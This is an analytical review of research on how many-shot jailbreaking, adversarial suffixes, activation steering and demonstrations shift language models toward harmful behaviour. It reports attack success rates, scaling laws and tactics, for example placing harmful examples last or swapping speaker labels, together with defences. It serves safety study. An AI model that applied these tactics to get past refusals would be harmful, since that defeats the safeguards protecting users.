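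Because the exponent contains 1/α, small changes in the curve can change the count enormously. Suppose K is zero, the behaviour shows in a single token, and the required NLL is 1 bit, or a probability of one half.

| α | n* if C = 8 bits | n* if C = 16 bits | Effect of doubling C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | × 2 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 256 | × 4 |
| 0.2 | 32,768 | 1,048,576 | × 32 |

Two models with the same C can thus have counts of 8 and 32,768. The behaviour is equally likely in both at one shot, but the second model learns more slowly from demonstrations. An experimenter cannot tell from a count alone whether a behaviour starts out improbable or responds slowly to examples, and needs the whole curve to find out.

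When K is zero, halving L* has the same effect as doubling C. The choice of required rate therefore matters most when α is small, which is also when extrapolation is riskiest.

The law behind L* describes an average of logarithms, and the average probability is always at least as high as the probability that corresponds to the average NLL. An average NLL of 1 bit on one-word answers therefore guarantees a rate of at least one half. But the model may reach that rate with fewer than L* demonstrations, because a few questions on which it almost never gives the target answer can raise the average NLL sharply while hardly lowering the overall rate.

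No general rule converts a rate into an L* for long answers. Claude 2.0 went from giving almost no deceptive responses to giving mostly deceptive ones, while the NLL of any particular written answer stayed in the hundreds. The rate for long answers therefore has to be measured by sampling, and the fitted curve is mainly useful for comparing conditions.

### What moved the intercept and what moved the exponent

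Raising the intercept while the exponent stays fixed multiplies every threshold count by the same factor. Lowering the exponent multiplies the counts by a factor that grows without limit as the requirement gets stricter. Anthropic's researchers used this distinction to judge the effects of various changes to the prompt and the model.

The demonstrations normally appear as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the researchers first changed how the prompt marked the two speakers. On the insult questions, three such changes shifted the intercept substantially but left the slope about the same. The shift favoured the target behaviour, possibly because the safety training had used the standard format and carried over less well to others. If that is right, part of the intercept reflects how familiar the format is to the model, and the count needed to elicit the same behaviour can vary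 with the format.

Ordinary safety training moved the intercept as well. The researchers fitted curves at several stages of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses, and of reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for responses that a scoring system rates highly. Both made the target behaviour less likely at low shot counts, but neither reduced the exponent or noticeably changed the floor K. By this measure, the training did not slow the model's shift from its default to the target behaviour as demonstrations were added.

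Reinforcement learning can also make a model more confident in general, which raises the NLL of anything it would not have written itself. To test whether this explained the higher intercept, the researchers rescaled the model's output probabilities to make them less extreme. The best setting lowered the intercept only slightly compared with how much training had raised it.

Next they trained directly on many-shot prompts. In the supervised version, the prompts had up to ten demonstrations, harmful or harmless, and the correct final response was always harmless. They then tested with up to 30 demonstrations. The intercept rose again, and the exponent for harmful demonstrations hardly changed. With harmless demonstrations, the slope went to nearly zero because the model had already learned to answer harmlessly without examples. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model also left the exponent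 for harmful demonstrations unchanged.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer shots to reach a given probability. But the appendix reports a different pattern in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, this law fitted well:

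NLL(n, N) = C_n (1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

N is the number of parameters, and the second term replaces K. The exponent for shots, α_n, is the same at every model size, so a larger model needs fewer demonstrations to reach a given NLL only because its floor is lower. The law did not fit the psychopathy questions. A larger model could therefore need fewer demonstrations because it learns faster or because its floor is lower, and the reason seems to vary with the task.

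### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, obtained a different result when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller open model. They first confirmed that its NLL followed a power law in the number of shots. Then they trained it on about 4,000 examples, a mix of many-shot prompts that ended in an appropriate response and ordinary conversations. After this training, the slope was zero or slightly upward on three of their four test sets, so more demonstrations no longer made the target behaviour more likely. On the fourth set, a shallow downward slope remained.

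With 48 demonstrations of insults, the original model gave an inappropriate response about 96 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model at most 3 per cent, as judged by two other language models. Fine-tuning lowered the rate on one set of harmful requests from about 45 per cent to 2 per cent. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original at labelling the digits of a string as odd or even, an artificial task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt. That result is some evidence that a developer can reduce this exponent without damaging in-context learning as a whole.

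Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anthropic's result to their training data, which included prompts with non-standard speaker labels. They report that without these prompts the model did not generalise beyond its training set. The range of demonstration counts may also matter. Their training prompts had between 8 and 65 demonstrations and their tests stopped at 48, so few of the tested lengths were outside the trained range, and a flat curve is a weaker result there than it would be beyond that range. Anthropic trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to thirty.

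On the test set where a slope remained, they judged that jailbreaks start at an NLL of about 1.0 per token, and projected that the fine-tuned model would reach this at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. The slope is so shallow that a small change in this threshold would greatly change the projection. If jailbreaks began at an NLL only a few per cent lower, the same slope would imply roughly 2,100 shots.

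Even without fine-tuning, removing the standard speaker labels from the user's text, so that the demonstrations had to use made-up ones, eliminated almost all jailbreaks on the three sets of harmful requests. In Anthropic's models, by contrast, changing the labels had if anything made demonstrations more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that jailbreaks fell partly because their 8-billion-parameter model could not follow unfamiliar labels. If so, when a weak model needs many demonstrations, the reason may be that it does not understand them. The two judges also disagreed about the original model's responses to the insult questions with made-up labels. One found 27 per cent of them appropriate and the other 46 per cent. If the true rate were near one half, a gap that large could put the judges' figures on opposite sides of it.

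### What the demonstrations are about

So far, the demonstrations and the final question have come from the same collection. When Anthropic's researchers separated them, they found that the variety of the demonstrations mattered. On questions from the deceptive category, showing Claude 2.0 demonstrations from the discriminatory category alone had no effect, but a mix of demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception itself. In most of the other categories, leaving out the matching demonstrations reduced the effect, but the rate still rose steadily with the number of shots.

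One interpretation is that the model must infer what the examples have in common. Examples from a single category fit a narrow pattern that doesn't include the final question, while varied examples make a broad pattern more plausible. On this view, a threshold count depends on both the model's resistance to the behaviour and how clearly the examples identify it. Two experimenters who measured the same behaviour, one with a narrow set of examples and the other with a varied set, could report very different counts, and one of them might find no threshold.

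### Demonstrations combined with other input

Anthropic's researchers added a 20-token adversarial suffix to prompts with different numbers of demonstrations. The suffix made harmful responses far more likely when there were no demonstrations, but made much less difference when there were many. These results do not support the idea that the effects of different inputs add up, as one might expect if input length measured a distance. In that case, a suffix that covered half the distance would halve the number of demonstrations needed.

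They suspect that the suffix's effect depended on its position in the prompt, which changed as they added shots. In a follow-up, they searched for a suffix with ten demonstrations already in place and attached it only to the final question. Its effect then did not depend strongly on the number of shots. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because the follow-up changed both how they found the suffix and where they put it. Whatever the explanation, the suffix in the first experiment did not contribute a fixed number of bits that one could subtract from the distance.

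Text meant to counteract the demonstrations is just as uneven in its effect. Prompts with 205 demonstrations produced a harmful response 61 per cent of the time. Putting 20 demonstrations of refusal at the start reduced this only to 54 per cent, while a short written warning before and after the demonstrations reduced it to 2 per cent.

Position may be part of the reason. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that one fixed safety demonstration at the end of the prompt substantially reduced the success of such attacks on both open models and models available only through a company's servers. The paper also tracked the model's internal state for the same final question and found that it moved steadily away from the region associated with refusals as the number of harmful demonstrations grew. This is about as close as the many-shot literature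 comes to observing a distance directly.

### Flipped labels and broad misalignment

Researchers have also used demonstrations to contradict what a model learned in pretraining, its first stage of training on a large body of text. In a flipped-label experiment, the demonstrations deliberately use the wrong labels, such as calling favourable film reviews negative and unfavourable ones positive. The default behaviour is to use the labels in their normal sense, and the target behaviour is to reverse them. Nobody trained the model to refuse, so any resistance comes from the labels' ordinary meaning.

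*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) varied the share of demonstrations with flipped labels and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that is 80 per cent accurate with normal labels should drop to 20 per cent if it follows completely flipped ones. Large models' accuracy fell below 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Small models' accuracy stayed relatively flat and often did not fall below 50 per cent even when every label was flipped. In those cases, the prompt did not contain enough flipped demonstrations to reverse the small models' answers, but the result would be the same whether a model ignored the demonstrations or relied strongly on the labels' usual meanings.

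Adding more demonstrations does not necessarily make a model fully reverse its label predictions. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models became significantly better than chance at flipped labels but remained much less certain of them than of normal ones. Their predictions levelled off, and a gap remained when the demonstrations filled the context window. Models learned arbitrary labels with no prior meaning more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones.

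In the power law, a plateau like this means a floor K above zero. Some finite number of demonstrations is then enough to meet a modest requirement, such as being right more often than not, but no number is enough to meet a strict one, such as being as certain as with normal labels. This case is clearer than that of the forbidden requests because the answers are short, so the floor cannot come from the many ways of wording an answer.

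The limit seems to apply to prompting more than to the model itself. On one task, where the model judges whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that demonstrations alone worked very badly when the answers were flipped. Fine-tuning did much better, and fine-tuning combined with demonstrations did especially well. Training can thus produce a behaviour that no number of demonstrations would elicit.

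The target behaviour can also be much broader than the demonstrations. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow field starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Demonstrations in the prompt can have a similar effect without training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with several prompt layouts and questions that were not among the examples. Harmful answers in the prompt were not enough by themselves to cause broad misalignment. Broad misalignment increased when the prompt presented those answers as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult, but only in some models.

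Both presentations can use the same number of harmful examples, so a count for this behaviour means little unless the experimenter also states how the prompt introduced the examples. The effect also depended on what the examples contained and whose messages they appeared to be.

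## Demonstrations as evidence: prior odds and evidence per example

The power law describes how quickly a response becomes more likely as demonstrations accumulate, but not why demonstrations have any effect. A common explanation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In this account, a model has learned from its training text that there are several kinds of conversation, such as ones with prose answers and ones with rhyming answers. Each demonstration is evidence about which kind the model is continuing.

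### Prior odds plus evidence

Suppose there are only two kinds of conversation, the default kind and the target kind. The odds of the target kind before any demonstration are the prior odds. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds, for each shot, by the probability of seeing that shot in a conversation of the target kind divided by the probability of seeing it in one of the default kind. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If every shot has the same ratio, then

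log-odds after n shots = prior log-odds + n × e

where e, the evidence per shot, is the base-two logarithm of the ratio.

With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the log-odds start at −9.97 bits. If each shot adds half a bit, they reach zero after 9.97 / 0.5 = 19.9 shots, so the threshold count for a rate of one half is 20. Half a bit is fairly weak evidence. A yes/no demonstration supplies that much if its answer is almost certain in a conversation of the target kind and 71 per cent likely in one of the default kind.

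In this example the rate is 0.1 per cent with no shots, 3 per cent with 10, 51 per cent with 20 and 97 per cent with 30. Every shot adds the same half bit of evidence, but most of the change in the rate comes within a few shots of the threshold. A sudden change in behaviour therefore does not indicate that any one shot was decisive.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* uses the same formula with one refinement. A model may sometimes show the target behaviour even in a conversation of the default kind, and may sometimes fail to show it in one of the target kind. So the paper computes the observed rate as

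rate = r_default + (r_target − r_default) × probability of the target kind

where r_default and r_target are the rates of the behaviour in the two kinds of conversation. If r_default is not zero, the rate with no shots overstates the prior.

The paper reports rates for seven models that accept both images and text, with 0, 4, 8 and 12 demonstrations. The rate rose at every step in all seven. In the text condition, the average over the models went from 23 to 42, 50 and 59 per cent. In log-odds, the first four demonstrations added about 1.3 bits, and each later group of four added only about half a bit. The simple formula correctly predicts an increase, but it also predicts equal steps. Later demonstrations may have supplied less evidence, or r_target may be well below 100 per cent, which would also flatten the curve, but four data points are too few to distinguish these explanations.

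### One count, two unknowns

Solving the simple formula for n gives the threshold count:

n* = (required log-odds − prior log-odds) / e

The count depends on a ratio, so very different models can share it. Here are three imaginary ones:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 32 |
| Evidence per shot (bits) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Rate with no shots | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 3% |
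| Rate with 10 shots | 3% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Rate with 20 shots | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| Rate with 30 shots | 97% | 99.9% | 85% |

All three models need 20 shots to reach a rate of one half, although the target behaviour starts out about a thousand times rarer in B than in A. B reaches that rate with the same number of shots because each one has twice the effect it has in A. The threshold count therefore doesn't measure how far the behaviour is from a model's default.

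Counting the shots needed to reach a second rate makes it possible to estimate both the evidence per shot and the prior. The models need 14, 17 and 8 shots respectively to reach 10 per cent. Going from 10 to 50 per cent takes 3.17 bits, which A gains over about six shots, so each shot adds about half a bit. A needs 20 shots to reach 50 per cent, where the log odds are zero, so its prior is roughly −10 bits.

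This calculation works only if each shot adds the same amount. In Anthropic's results for Claude 2.0, the later shots added much less. When this happens, the experimenter has to choose a formula for the curve's shape, and the estimate of the prior depends partly on that choice.

### A theorem about mixtures

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result of the same form before the many-shot experiments appeared. They write the probability distribution of everything a model might produce as a mixture:

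P = w P_target + (1 − w) P_rest

P_target is a component that shows an undesired behaviour, P_rest is everything else, and w is the weight of P_target before any prompt. Any distribution can be split this way, so the equation alone assumes almost nothing. The theorem depends on two stronger assumptions. The first is that P_target behaves badly on average after every possible prompt. The second is that the two components remain distinguishable: in text drawn from P_target, the natural log-probability of each new sentence must on average be higher under P_target than under P_rest by at least β, however much text comes before it.

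The quantity β is thus a minimum amount of evidence per sentence. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1, and they show that some prompt of length

(1/β) × (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

brings the model's average score to within ε of the level that defines the undesired component, or below it. The term log 1/w is the gap that the evidence has to close, and the other two terms are a margin. A component with a very small weight needs only a slightly longer prompt, because the length grows with the logarithm of 1/w. Halving w adds 0.69/β sentences.

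They derive similar bounds for some common precautions. If a developer samples n responses and keeps the best behaved, the bound grows by (log n)/β. If the developer puts a fixed instruction at the start, the bound grows by an amount roughly proportional to the instruction's length.

For Llama-family models, log 1/w is estimated at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. The undesired component therefore has a weight between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. With ε = 0.1, the bound is between about one and seven sentences. In an experiment on Llama-2 13B chat, the fitted values gave a transition at about three sentences, close to where the behaviour actually changed. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

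These figures are indirect estimates. Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to show the undesired behaviour and used it in place of P_target. They estimated w and β by fitting a line to a curve that the theory only bounds from above. If the evidence per sentence shrinks as the prompt grows, there is no constant β, although they also give a version of the assumption in which the evidence decays as a power law.

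The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists. Its proof uses text drawn from the undesired component, and an experimenter's own demonstrations may supply less evidence per sentence than this text. Other prompts may work with fewer sentences than the bound. The bound therefore doesn't predict a threshold count, even if all the assumptions hold.

They repeated the experiment on the pretrained model, before any training for good behaviour, and estimated a β about five times smaller for both behaviours they tested. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes undesired behaviour less likely at the start but also easier to distinguish from the rest. If so, the same training would change both unknowns, lowering the prior and strengthening the evidence, and the threshold count could go up, stay the same or go down.

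### A scaling law with a prior in it

Wolf and colleagues needed a stand-in for the hidden component, but one can also estimate the prior from an ordinary curve of probability against shots. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for this purpose. With two tasks, the target T and the default D, it is

p(next answer) = [ρ_T p_T^(Kn+1) + ρ_D p_D^(Kn+1)] / [ρ_T p_T^(Kn) + ρ_D p_D^(Kn)]

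Here ρ_T and ρ_D are the prior probabilities of the two tasks, and p_T and p_D are the probabilities that each task assigns to a demonstrated answer. After n shots, a task's weight is its prior multiplied by the probability it assigns to the n demonstrated answers. The formula uses these weights to average the two tasks' predictions for the next answer.

K is the efficiency coefficient. An ideal Bayesian learner that took each example as one full observation would have K = 1, and K = 0.1 means ten shots count as one observation. Arora and colleagues added K because real examples contain several tokens and vary in how informative they are. The evidence per shot is K log₂(p_T / p_D). If p_T is 0.9 and p_D is 0.1, the evidence per shot is 3.17 bits with K = 1, and reaching even odds from a prior of 1 to 1,000 takes between three and four shots. With K = 0.1, it takes about 31.

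When the prior is very low, each parameter can be read from a different part of the curve. The curve starts near p_D and ends near p_T. Its steepness then gives K, and the number of shots before it rises gives the prior.

The first test of the formula used small models trained from scratch on artificial text. Five random processes each generated an equal share of the text, so the true priors were known to be equal. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. Longer demonstrations mostly led to a higher K, which makes sense because they contain more information.

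When the researchers fitted each whole curve, their Bayesian formula and three alternatives did about equally well. They then fitted only the first 5 per cent of the points and predicted the remaining 95 per cent. The average error, as a fraction of the mean probability, was 0.049 for the Bayesian formula, 0.062 for the power law and 0.114 for the modified power law from Anthropic's appendix. The modified law's extra parameter seems to have made its predictions worse.

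Next they fine-tuned the small models on text from just one of the five processes. Modest amounts of this training changed the priors strongly and suddenly, but had much less effect on what the models had learned about each process. Larger models needed more training before their priors changed. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two given responses, changed both the priors and the probabilities within each process, including the favoured process. All four formulas fitted less well as this training went on.

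The Bayesian formula's advantage in prediction comes from tests on artificial text. The researchers also gave reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, but there they compared only how well each formula fitted the curves. The average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.168 for the power law, 0.164 for the modified power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve, which has no Bayesian derivation, fitted slightly and significantly better than the Bayesian formula. These errors are all several times larger than the roughly 0.03 on the artificial text, so the fitted parameters deserve less trust.

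Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In the fits, tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough demonstrations the estimated probability of the harmful task still rose close to one in both versions. They take this as evidence that tuning changed the prior but not the model's knowledge of the task. In Anthropic's earlier fits, training similarly changed the intercept but not the exponent. Both conclusions depend on the formula, and Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners, since other formulas fit equally well.

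### Evidence that weakens as it accumulates

A constant K slows the learning down but still gives the fiftieth shot the same effect as the first. Bigelow and colleagues, in a paper from November 2025 that they revised in March 2026, let the effect decline. Their formula, in natural logarithms, is

log-odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

where N is the number of shots, b is the prior log-odds and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The term a m is the effect of activation steering, a method that changes a model's internal state directly.

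If the evidence from the Nth example equals its negative log-likelihood above the floor, which follows the power law A N^(−α), then the total evidence from N examples is approximately γ N^(1−α), where γ = A / (1 − α). With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the total is the square root of N, so the first example adds 1 nat and the forty-ninth adds about 0.07.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point N*:

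N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 gives b = −6.91, so N* is 6.91², or about 48. A prior of 1 in 1,000,000 gives b = −13.82 and N* of about 191. The second prior is twice as far below zero in log-odds but requires four times as many shots. If every shot had the same effect (α = 0), the counts would be about 7 and 14.

The count again determines only the ratio of b to γ. A model with b = −13.82 and γ = 2 also has an N* of 48. If α is uncertain, the count doesn't determine even that ratio, since b = −13.82 and γ = 1 with an α of about 0.32 would also give an N* of 48. But the log-odds with no shots and no steering equal b, so an experimenter who can read them from the model's token probabilities can measure the prior directly and use the rest of the curve to estimate γ and α.

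To steer a model, Bigelow and colleagues take its average internal state on one set of inputs, subtract the average on a contrasting set, and add m times the difference to the state at one layer. According to the formula, this shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the number of shots, so steering can replace demonstrations. If steering adds 2 nats, the number of shots needed, N*, drops from 48 to 24 with a prior of 1 in 1,000, and from 191 to 140 with a prior of 1 in 1,000,000. The same steering replaces more shots when the prior is lower (51 rather than 24) because each later shot adds less to the log-odds. Steering against the behaviour raises N* in the same way.

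They interpret steering as a change to the prior and shots as evidence. The measured behaviour can't confirm that distinction, because the formula simply adds a m and b. The experiments do test whether the two effects add.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions about personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 128, combined each number with many steering strengths, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of demonstrations. For each question set, they fitted four parameters (a, b, γ and α) to 725 of these averages.

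The formula's predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones at steering strengths left out of the fit. Repeating the analysis gave correlations of 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The formula's predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with the observed ones on a three-way task with flipped labels, although the model needed many more shots there than for the personas. The correlation was 0.87 on personas that the model already tended to match.

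These are strong results for such a simple formula, but the tests were fairly easy because only the steering strength was new. The fit had already used the same persona, model and range of shots. Predictions can also correlate well with observations while being off by a constant factor. Nobody has yet shown that the formula can be fitted to a few shots of one behaviour and then predict the threshold for another.

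Steering also worked only up to a certain strength, which varied with the persona. Beyond that, the answers drifted towards chance even after many demonstrations. The narcissism questions needed more demonstrations to reach the crossover than the other four sets and responded less to small amounts of steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the signal for this persona is weak, which would reduce the effect of both demonstrations and steering. If so, the higher count comes at least partly from weak evidence.

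### Where the curves part

Bigelow and colleagues use the power law to derive how evidence accumulates, but their final formula does not give a power law for the NLL. For a one-word answer, the NLL is log(1 + 1/odds). With no shots, it is finite and set by the prior, whereas the ordinary power law is infinite at zero. With many shots, the NLL is approximately 1/odds, which shrinks as e^(−γ N^(1−α)), faster than any power of N. On log-log axes, the curve starts nearly flat and then bends down increasingly steeply, while a power law without a floor is a straight line.

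The difference can be large even when the curves agree at two points. The table compares the log-odds curve (prior of 1 in 1,000, γ = 1, α = 0.5) with a power law that has no floor and the same NLL at 1 and 48 shots. The power law's exponent is 0.56.

| Shots | Probability from the log-odds curve | Probability from the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | undefined |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 3% | 23% |
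| 48 | 51% | 51% |
| 192 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 768 | almost exactly 100% | 86% |

The log-odds curve reaches 99 per cent at about 132 shots, and the power law at about 93,000. An experimenter who stopped at 48 shots and extrapolated could report either number, depending on the formula. Measurements at intermediate counts would easily distinguish these two curves. In practice, each formula has parameters that can be adjusted to fit the data, which is probably why Arora and colleagues found so little difference on real models.

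The curves also end at different levels. A power law with a positive floor levels off at a probability below one, and Arora and colleagues' formula levels off at p_T. The log-odds curve always approaches certainty, so it cannot represent a behaviour that stays uncertain however many examples the prompt contains. Earlier work found this kind of behaviour with flipped labels. The log-odds curve would predict that a finite number of examples brings such a behaviour to 99 per cent, when no number does.

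### Whether models really update like this

A curve can have the right shape even if the model does nothing like Bayesian inference. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested more directly by checking for the martingale property, which any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data carries no information.

Their example is a drug trial with 100 patients, half of whom have finished. Suppose a model reads the first 50 results and gives the next patient a 60 per cent chance of recovery. One could instead let the model make up results for the next 49 patients, add them to the prompt and ask about the last one. The made-up results contain no information that the model didn't already have. Individual runs will differ, but averaged over many runs the prediction should still be 60 per cent. In symbols, for every k,

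p(result n+1 given the first n results) = p(result n+k given the first n results)

If the average changes, the model has altered its prediction by reading its own guesses, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on artificial data with known answers, using Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The martingale property held over short runs of generated results, but over longer runs the predictions drifted in some settings. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way Bayesian learning requires. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. All four models are now old. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the martingale approach with a way to stabilise a model's predictions so that they become coherent.

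If a model's predictions depend on the order of the examples, then "evidence per shot" can't be a fixed property of a shot. In *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization*, Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) accept that the violations rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that the total code length (the sum of the NLLs over a whole sequence) can stay close to that of a Bayesian predictor. Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula fits averages over many random prompts better than it fits the raw data. One can therefore use the log-odds formula to describe an average over random orders without assuming that it holds for any single prompt.

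The theoretical support is narrower than people sometimes suggest. A widely cited theorem shows that an ideal predictor can do implicit Bayesian inference if its training text comes from a mixture of simple random processes and meets certain conditions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the theorem does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts, but accepts that small transformers can come close to exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks.

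### Whether examples add along one dimension

The simple formula also assumes that every demonstration moves the model along a single dimension between its default behaviour and the target behaviour. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this with demonstrations in which an assistant complies with either a harmful request or a benign one. If the model learned only to comply, then the total number of demonstrations, and not the mix, should determine how often it complies with a new harmful request.

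Four open models each received 1,404 harmful requests twice, with a different random set of examples each time. With the total number of examples fixed, varying the share of harmful ones changed the compliance rate in all four models, so harmful and non-harmful examples are not interchangeable. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the differences were small and became consistently significant only from 32 examples upwards.

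Next they held the number of harmful examples fixed and added benign ones. They fitted the log-odds of compliance to the logarithm of each count plus one. The coefficient for benign examples was −0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.20 for Gemma-4-31B, so benign examples made these models less likely to comply. By the fitted equation, adding 63 benign examples to a prompt that had none would roughly halve the odds of compliance. The coefficient was indistinguishable from zero for OLMo-3.1-32B and slightly positive, at 0.03, for GPT-OSS-20B.

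In a Bayesian account, benign examples can have a negative effect because they may be evidence for a helpful and harmless assistant, and so against the target behaviour. *Posterior Reweighting* includes a negative term of this kind, and its results are consistent with it. In its text condition, the average rate over the seven models was 42 per cent with four harmful demonstrations alone and 37 per cent when four safe ones were added. But the sign of such a term depends on the model, since Dai and Patel got different signs from different models using the same pool of benign examples.

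The effect of benign examples changed even within one model's training. OLMo's developers released versions from several stages, and benign examples increased harmful compliance after supervised fine-tuning, with a coefficient of 0.09. After direct preference optimisation, the effect had disappeared. If an experimenter's prompts mixed benign and harmful examples, the threshold count could therefore change between these versions partly because the benign examples had stopped contributing, even if the harmful examples had the same effect as before.

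Dai and Patel also started every demonstrated answer with a fixed phrase, to test whether a model would copy the phrase even when it didn't comply. When Llama-3.1-8B refused a request, it still began with the neutral phrase 87 per cent of the time. Gemma almost never copied the phrases when it refused. In Llama, at least, the demonstrations could teach the phrase without teaching compliance, so a figure for "evidence per shot" has to refer to a stated behaviour.

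The order of the examples is the biggest problem for the simple formula, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. With 32 benign and 32 harmful examples, three of the four models complied most often when the harmful ones came last, right before the final request. Their compliance rates were higher than when the harmful examples came first, by about 13 percentage points for OLMo, 19 for Llama and 35 for Gemma. If the required rate lies between a model's two rates, the same 64 examples are enough only when the harmful ones come last.

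## Optimised inputs: adversarial suffixes and soft prompts

People write demonstrations and instructions to make sense to a reader, whereas an automated search selects inputs only by how likely they make the target output. The inputs it finds are often far shorter than written ones. Their lengths depend on how good the search is rather than on anyone's skill at writing prompts, so they may be less objective than they seem.

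### What a search can establish

To search for an adversarial suffix, the experimenter fixes a request and a target response. A program then changes the suffix a few tokens at a time, keeping the changes that lower the target's negative log-likelihood (NLL). The search stops when the model produces the target or after a set number of steps.

Soft prompts are easier to search for than token sequences because they consist of real numbers, which gradient descent can adjust in many small steps. Tokens are discrete, so the gradient only helps identify which replacements are worth trying.

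If a program finds a six-token suffix that works, anyone with the model can run it and confirm that the shortest working suffix has at most six tokens. If the program finds no five-token suffix, one could still exist, and so could a two-token one, because there are too many strings to try more than a tiny fraction of them. For the same reason, failing at every length up to 50 would not show that no suffix works.

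The search budget, the number of steps the program may take, partly determines how far the reported length lies above the true minimum. Under a fixed budget, longer suffixes can do worse than shorter ones, even though there are far more of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that longer prompts usually need more steps, so they allow 20 per cent more steps each time their program lengthens the prompt.

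The search budget can also distort comparisons between models. Two models might both have a shortest suffix of four tokens, but if the search makes slower progress on the second, the same number of steps might find a four-token suffix for the first and only a nine-token one for the second. The experimenter would then report that the behaviour is further from the second model's default, when that model is only harder to search.

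### Reachable outputs

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats prompting as a problem in control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as aircraft. The existing text is the initial state x₀, and the added prompt is the control input u. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some u makes the model produce y under greedy decoding. The reachable set R^k(x₀) contains every output that some prompt of at most k tokens can produce. In these terms, the threshold count for an output is the smallest k for which R^k(x₀) contains it.

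They also define a measure for a whole collection of pairs (x₀, y). A model is k-ε controllable on the collection if

probability that y is not in R^k(x₀) ≤ ε

for a pair drawn at random. If prompts of up to ten tokens can produce the stated output for 97 pairs in 100, the model is 10-0.03 controllable. The definition refers to all possible prompts, and a search can miss some that work, so the measured share of failures is an upper limit on the true share.

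In the experiments, each initial state was a passage from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers looked for a prompt which, placed in front of the passage, would make a chosen token the model's next one. They tried lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens. The table shows how often they succeeded:

| Chosen token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next in Wikitext | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
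| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first test is the easiest, since the model often already assigns the real next token a high probability. The third result is more surprising, because most tokens in a vocabulary are poor continuations of any given passage, yet the search made nearly half of them the most likely next token. In some cases, four tokens or fewer were enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

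If the length of an optimised prompt measured distance, less likely targets should need longer prompts. Bhargava and colleagues found that a target's NLL before any prompt was a poor predictor of the length needed, although targets with a low enough NLL never needed a long prompt. Among the evenly drawn targets that the search reached, the length needed was about the same whether the model had ranked the token near the top of its vocabulary or near the bottom.

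That comparison leaves out the 54 per cent of evenly drawn targets for which the search found no prompt that worked. Falcon-7b's success rate fell from 97 to 89 to 46 per cent across the three tests, so a target's initial probability seems to affect whether ten tokens are enough. When ten are enough, the initial probability is a poor guide to how many are needed. A two-token result is therefore weak evidence that the target was close to the model's default.

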